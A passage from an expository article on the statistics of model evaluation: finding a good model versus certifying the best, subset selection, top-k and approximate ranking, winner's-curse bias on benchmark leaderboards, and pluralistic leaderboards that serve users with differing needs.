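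*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) turned this idea into a theory. If m of n candidates are better than the rest by ε, finding one of them takes on the order of (n/m)/ε² measurements. Proving that it is within ε of the best takes on the order of n/ε², because any untested candidate could be much better than the others. With 100 candidate prompts, 20 of them good, the proof takes about 20 times as many measurements, ignoring constants.

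Their example used 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* contest that readers had rated as funny or not. LUCB needed several million simulated ratings to certify that a caption was within about 0.32 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1. A procedure designed to find a good caption without certifying it settled on one several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB did for a large range of tolerances.

The drawback is that the evaluator doesn't know when the search has succeeded. This is acceptable when choosing among thousands of prompts or settings. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2023) notes that finding the exact best can be prohibitively difficult in such large problems. But a buyer choosing among ten models can briefly test them all with little effort, and will usually want evidence that the choice was a good one.

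### Shortlists and approximate rankings

Sometimes the evaluator needs a shortlist. The oldest method for producing one is *subset selection*, which Shanti Gupta introduced in 1956. It returns a set that contains the best candidate with a chosen probability. *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures* (Gupta and Panchapakesan, 1971) describes the basic rule, which keeps every candidate whose average is within a distance d of the highest average. For ten candidates with separate measurements and equal bell-shaped noise, a 95% guarantee requires d to be 3.42 standard errors. If each average has a standard error of 2 points, the set includes every candidate whose average is within 6.8 points of the highest.

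The guarantee holds whatever the gaps between the models are, but the size of the set depends on them. If one model is far ahead, the set usually contains only that model. If all ten are equally good, it contains 9.5 of them on average, which is the highest average possible. Yang explains in *Some Results in the Theory of Subset Selection Procedures* that the method works with whatever sample sizes are available. It therefore suits a finished test, when the evaluator can't collect more data. Later work such as *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) tries to make the set as small as possible.

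Top-k identification is more suitable when the next stage has a fixed number of places, such as when experts can examine only three models in depth. Chen, Li and Qiao (2017), in *Nearly Instance Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Top-k Arm Selection*, define each candidate's gap as the smallest change in its mean score that would alter the top k. A near tie therefore requires many more evaluations only when it is between a candidate in the top k and one outside it.

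An evaluator can avoid that extra testing by requiring only that the chosen group be nearly as good on average as the true top k. If a group of five includes one model that is 5 points worse than the one it displaced, the average falls by only 1 point. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that when the candidates are spread fairly evenly and k is a fixed share of the field, their measure of difficulty grows at most in proportion to n/√ε, while the older measure grows at least in proportion to n/ε.

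The last option is approximate ranking, which Heckel and colleagues proposed in 2018. It allows up to h wrong candidates in the top k. Their algorithm separates only the clearest k−h candidates at the top from the clearest n−k−h at the bottom, then fills the remaining places arbitrarily. As expected, this reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of about h in a simulated search for the top 35 of 263 public proposals, based on the PlaNYC survey. Approximate ranking suits large batches in which a few mistakes do little harm, such as choosing 100 of 1,000 prompts for further work.

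The table compares these goals for eight models with scores of 80, 79, 78, 70, 69, 60, 50 and 40. It gives the sums of 1/gap², which leave out constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Sum | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best | 22,700 | Even a 1-point difference matters |
| Any model within 2 points of the best | 7,700 | Small differences don't affect the decision |
| Exact top two | 22,800 | The next stage has two places and both must be right |
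| Top two, one may be wrong | 530 | The next stage can tolerate a mistake |
| Exact top three | 710 | The next stage has three places |
| Full order | 50,300 | Every position matters |

Among these models, naming the top three is about 32 times easier than naming the best. If a second test is already planned, the evaluator should look at the first-round scores before deciding how many models to shortlist, and set the cutoff at a wide gap between scores.

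### Why the winner's score is too high

The winner of any search tends to have a score that is too high, as with private testing on Chatbot Arena. Suppose ten models are equally good and each model's average score has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the winner's score is about 0.03, or 3 points, too high.

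The bias is smaller when the models really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. For ten candidates, the bias is 1.54 times the standard deviation of the measured scores, multiplied by the share of their variance that comes from noise. The bias falls from 3.1 points to 2.2 if the ten models' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and to about 1 if that standard deviation is 6 points.

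Even a comparison between one new model and the current one can be biased if the evaluator adopts the new model only when it scores higher. Suppose the new model is 2 points worse, and the standard error of the difference is also 2 points. The new model scores higher 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured difference is about 3 points too favourable to it on average.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the bias on 14 language-model benchmarks. The method draws a random sample of tasks, smaller than the full benchmark and with repeats allowed, and ranks the models again on that sample. It then measures how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The correction is the average excess over thousands of samples, scaled down to match the full number of tasks.

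The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, had 173 entries in a February 2026 snapshot. Two entries shared the lead with 79.2%, and the correction was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Each of the joint leaders came first in only about 30% of the random samples. Xu and colleagues placed 13 entries in the leading tier, based on intervals containing 80% of each entry's ranks across the samples. With 99% intervals, the tier grew to 29 entries.

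They checked the correction by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced the difference to 0.73 points. Testing on half the tasks makes the bias about 1.4 times as large as on the full benchmark.

Using the same questions for every model reduces the bias, because luck that helps all the models equally can't change the winner. If the errors of ten equally good models have a correlation of 0.75, the bias is half as large as with independent errors. A larger benchmark also helps, but Xu and colleagues point out that halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

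The most direct way to remove selection bias from the winner's score is to test the winner again on fresh questions and report only the new score. With 500 fresh questions, a score of 80% still has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the size of the lead matters, the evaluator has to test the runner-up on the same fresh questions, because comparing the winner's new score with the runner-up's old one would be unfair. If the evaluator uses the new results to choose a different winner, that model's score is biased again.

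If all the finalists have answered the same questions, the one with the highest average is still the natural choice, even if its score is inflated. The bias matters when someone relies on the score itself, for example to decide whether a model meets a required accuracy of 80%.

### When the whole order is worth having

So far, the evaluator has had one decision to make. A leaderboard publisher, however, serves many readers, who have different needs and may not all be able to use the same models.

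*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, January 2026) shows what can go wrong when users have different needs. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard ranks the models in the majority's order, so its top three are a, b and c, the three worst models for 40% of users. Head-to-head win rates can't reveal this problem, because they would be the same for a different population in which every user's favourite is a, b or c.

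Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose a leaderboard that is *locally stable* at every cutoff. For each k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer any given lower-ranked model to all of the top k. In the example, the top three fail this test because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. Moving f to second place makes the leaderboard locally stable at every cutoff.

When choosing a group of k models, their algorithm guarantees a weaker version of this property, in which the share of dissatisfied users can exceed 1/k by a constant factor. The number of comparisons it needs per user is roughly proportional to k. They also used Chatbot Arena votes in different prompt categories to simulate users of 20 leading models. When users' preferences stayed close to the ranking for their category, the Bradley–Terry order failed the test at the top four and top five, while the new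 methods passed at every cutoff.

This is a good argument for looking beyond the single best model, but it doesn't require an exact order. Stability depends on which models are in the top k, and one of the two algorithms adds models in blocks whose internal order is arbitrary. If the publisher knows the main groups of users, a shortlist with the best model for each group serves them just as well. A leaderboard that is stable at every cutoff is more useful when the groups are unknown or when readers will try different numbers of models.

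Differences in price and access are a stronger reason to measure every model. A reader who can afford only small models, or who has to run the model on private computers, may be unable to use any of the top five. With only a few such restrictions, the evaluator can search for the best model within each price range and among the downloadable models. If there are many combinations of restrictions, it is simpler to score every model and let readers filter the results.

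A leader may also be withdrawn or fail a security review. A shortlist usually covers this risk. If each of the top three models has an independent 10% chance of becoming unavailable, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. The risk is higher if they come from the same developer, since one legal or technical problem could affect them all. The shortlist should include models from different developers, but the order of the weak models still doesn't matter.

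Tracking progress at the frontier requires only finding the best model at each date and scoring it on fresh questions. Measuring how quickly cheap or open models catch up requires reliable scores for those models too. Rank is a poor measure of either trend because an unchanged model falls in the ranking whenever a better one appears.

Research into why models differ needs the broadest data. A study of how model size or training data affects accuracy needs to include weak models, because their failures are part of the evidence. Uniform evaluation is a sensible starting point because it measures every model on the same questions. The researcher still doesn't have to resolve near ties. Swapping two models' scores of 60.0% and 60.1% would hardly change the estimated effect of size, but settling their order could take more questions than the rest of the study.
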